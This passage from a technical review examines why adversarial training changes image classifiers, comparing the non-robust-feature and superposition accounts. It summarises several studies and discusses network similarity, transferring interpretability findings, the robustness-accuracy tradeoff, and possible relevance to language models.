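Li and colleagues also question how robust the robust features are. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that networks trained in the ordinary way on images made with a robust network became considerably robust. When Li and colleagues tested such networks with AutoAttack under an L∞ limit, they found only limited robustness, and hardly any in networks that had learned from the images without labels. Training on these images therefore passes on the robust network's useful features better than its resistance to attack.

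### Features that share dimensions

Superposition offers a different explanation, which concerns how a network stores features. A layer with 20 units can hold 100 features if each feature is a direction in the space of activations instead of a single unit. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others, an effect called interference. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one, and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present, the layer's reading of feature j is

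aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum is the interference. In ordinary images, most features are absent and the sum stays small. An attack can activate many features at once. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and an attack can change every feature by up to 0.1. It can raise the reading by 0.1 through feature j itself and by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 through the others.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. They trained small linear networks to pick the class with the most evidence in the input, and forced the information through a layer with fewer units than classes. The attacks they found closely matched those they had calculated from the interference between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When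 the layer had as many units as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They do not claim that superposition is necessary for vulnerability, and they expect its importance to vary between networks and attacks.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition. Their small networks compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. If W is the matrix whose columns are the features' directions, the number of features per unit is roughly

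‖W‖²_F / 20

because a feature that the network represents has a column of length about one, and a feature it drops has a column near zero. Making features rarer in the data increased both this number and the networks' vulnerability. Adversarial training lowered both. In the networks they illustrate, the average interference was about twice as large without adversarial training.

Researchers can't count features this way in a real image classifier because they have no list of them. Gorton and Lewis instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active features chosen from a large set. With the number of active features fixed, the reconstructions were more accurate for robust ResNet-18s than for a standard one. They take this as a sign of less superposition in the robust networks and say they know of no other explanation.

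The activations of robust networks may instead vary along fewer directions. Kong and colleagues found that robust networks tend to have steeper eigenspectra, meaning that a few directions account for more of the variance. A few features could then reconstruct more of the activity whether or not features overlapped. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations before training the autoencoders, which removes differences in overall size but not in how the variance is spread across directions. Comparing autoencoder error between robust and standard layers with matched eigenspectra would help distinguish the two explanations.

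Superposition and non-robust features may be parts of the same explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same kind of small network but made 30 of the 100 features strong, to represent robust features, and 70 weak, to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. On this account, adversarial training removes non-robust features, and superposition falls because fewer features remain.

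However, the experiment's setup made this outcome very likely. Strong features could reach 6 and weak ones only 0.2, while the attack's budget was a tenth of the average size of the input. By a rough calculation, the budget was between 1 and 1.4, five to seven times the highest value of a weak feature. The attack could therefore erase or fake several weak features at once. Features in a real classifier probably differ in strength more gradually, and Elimadi notes that the idea still needs testing there.

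### What each account predicts

| What adversarial training removes | Expected effect on similarity between networks | Expected effect on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile but real patterns in photographs | Rises if standard networks differ more in these patterns than in others | Clearer gradients and synthetic images |
| Patterns useful under one training objective | Rises mainly between networks trained with different objectives | Clearer gradients and synthetic images |
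| Interference between features | Rises if standard networks arrange their features differently | Possibly units that each respond to one thing |

Reduced superposition is the clearest reason to expect adversarial training to make single units easier to identify. If a network has fewer features than units, each feature could have its own unit. The human experiment gives this account little support, because people did about equally well on robust and standard units when they had photographs as examples. But it doesn't rule the account out, because adversarial training may reduce superposition without ending it, and features can be perpendicular to each other without lining up with units, as in the rotated example with fur and ears.

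Superposition suggests another reason for robust networks to converge. If every feature has its own perpendicular direction, two networks that represent the same features equally strongly can differ only by a rotation, so their CKA is 1. Networks whose features have to share dimensions can arrange them differently, which can lower their CKA. Adversarial training could therefore make networks more similar by reducing superposition, without changing which of the remaining features they use.

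Similarity could rise more if standard networks arrange their features more differently to begin with. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, how much the arrangements differed depended on the data. When features occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When a single underlying pattern governed which features occurred together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

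Features often occur together in photographs, so standard networks may already arrange them similarly. Stevinson and colleagues found similar arrangements in vision transformers that differed only in their starting weights. The pattern of overlap between class directions in the last layer correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across networks, depending on the dataset and layer width. Adversarial training could therefore make the arrangement of classes only slightly more similar across networks with the same architecture. Stevinson and colleagues leave the effect of adversarial training on the arrangement of features to future work.

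The most relevant evidence on features tied to one objective comes from Ghofrani and colleagues, who found that networks trained with and without labels looked more alike after adversarial training. This fits the account but supports it only weakly, because the comparison used attacked images.

### Carrying findings from one network to another

The practical hope, as Klabunde and colleagues describe it, is that if networks trained on a task are alike, researchers could apply what they learn from one to the others. For robust networks, this is more plausible for findings about directions than for findings about units. Suppose a linear map T turns network B's representation into network A's, so that R_A ≈ R_B T. If researchers find that a direction w in network A tracks fur, then

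R_B (T w) ≈ R_A w

and the direction T w should track fur in network B. A finding that unit 17 tracks fur carries over as a finding about one unit only if T happens to match that unit with a single unit in the other network.

Even for directions, a close fit on ordinary photographs doesn't show that T matches the same features. Fur and ears usually occur together, so T could match the fur direction in one network to an ear direction in the other. Inverted images can separate such features, as they do in the stitching test by Athanasiadis and colleagues. In a full test, people would also judge whether a label they gave to a direction in one robust network fits the matching direction in another.

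Other findings about one robust network might not hold for another at all. Robust networks with similar representations can still make different predictions, so an explanation of one network's mistakes may not apply to another's. The method of adversarial training also affects what a network ignores, so researchers would need to check a finding on networks trained by other methods before treating it as general.

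Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of data, no amount of training data can prevent this. The earlier example, with one strong coordinate that is correct 95% of the time and many weak ones, is based on their model. An L∞ attack can make the weak coordinates of one class look like those of the other. An attacked image then looks like an ordinary image of the other class whose strong coordinate is wrong. Such images make up 5% of ordinary data, so a classifier that is 99% accurate must get at least four-fifths of them right. It therefore gets at least four-fifths of the corresponding attacked images wrong, and its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

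The theorem doesn't establish how much accuracy a robust network must lose on real photographs. Among the networks that Klabunde and colleagues compared, adversarial training with an L2 budget of 3 lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 13 points. Some of the robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used in 2026 were more accurate than a standard ResNet-50, but they had different and mostly larger architectures and an L∞ budget, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy they lost by being trained for robustness.

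Accuracy matters less if researchers study a robust network only to understand the standard ones that people use. But a robust network lacks many of the features that make standard networks easy to mislead, so it would be a poor guide to those failures. In Nanda and colleagues' tests, robust networks' representations were also much less similar to standard networks' than standard networks' were to each other. A robust network might be a better guide to the robust features that standard networks also use. Springer and colleagues' attacks suggest that slightly robust networks share many of these features with standard ones, so a small perturbation budget is a sensible place to start. Researchers could find a feature in a slightly robust network, change it in photographs, and check whether a standard network's output changes as expected.

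All the experiments described here used image classifiers or small artificial tasks, so they provide no direct evidence about language models, but superposition is a reason to expect some connection. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, a language model, chooses among more than 128,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words) using a representation with 4,096 dimensions, so the tokens' directions cannot all be perpendicular. It is less clear which changes adversarial training should cover for text, because text changes by whole tokens rather than by tiny amounts as pixels can. One could train the model against limited changes to the numbers that represent each token inside it, then test whether this reduces superposition and whether people find the resulting features easier to identify.
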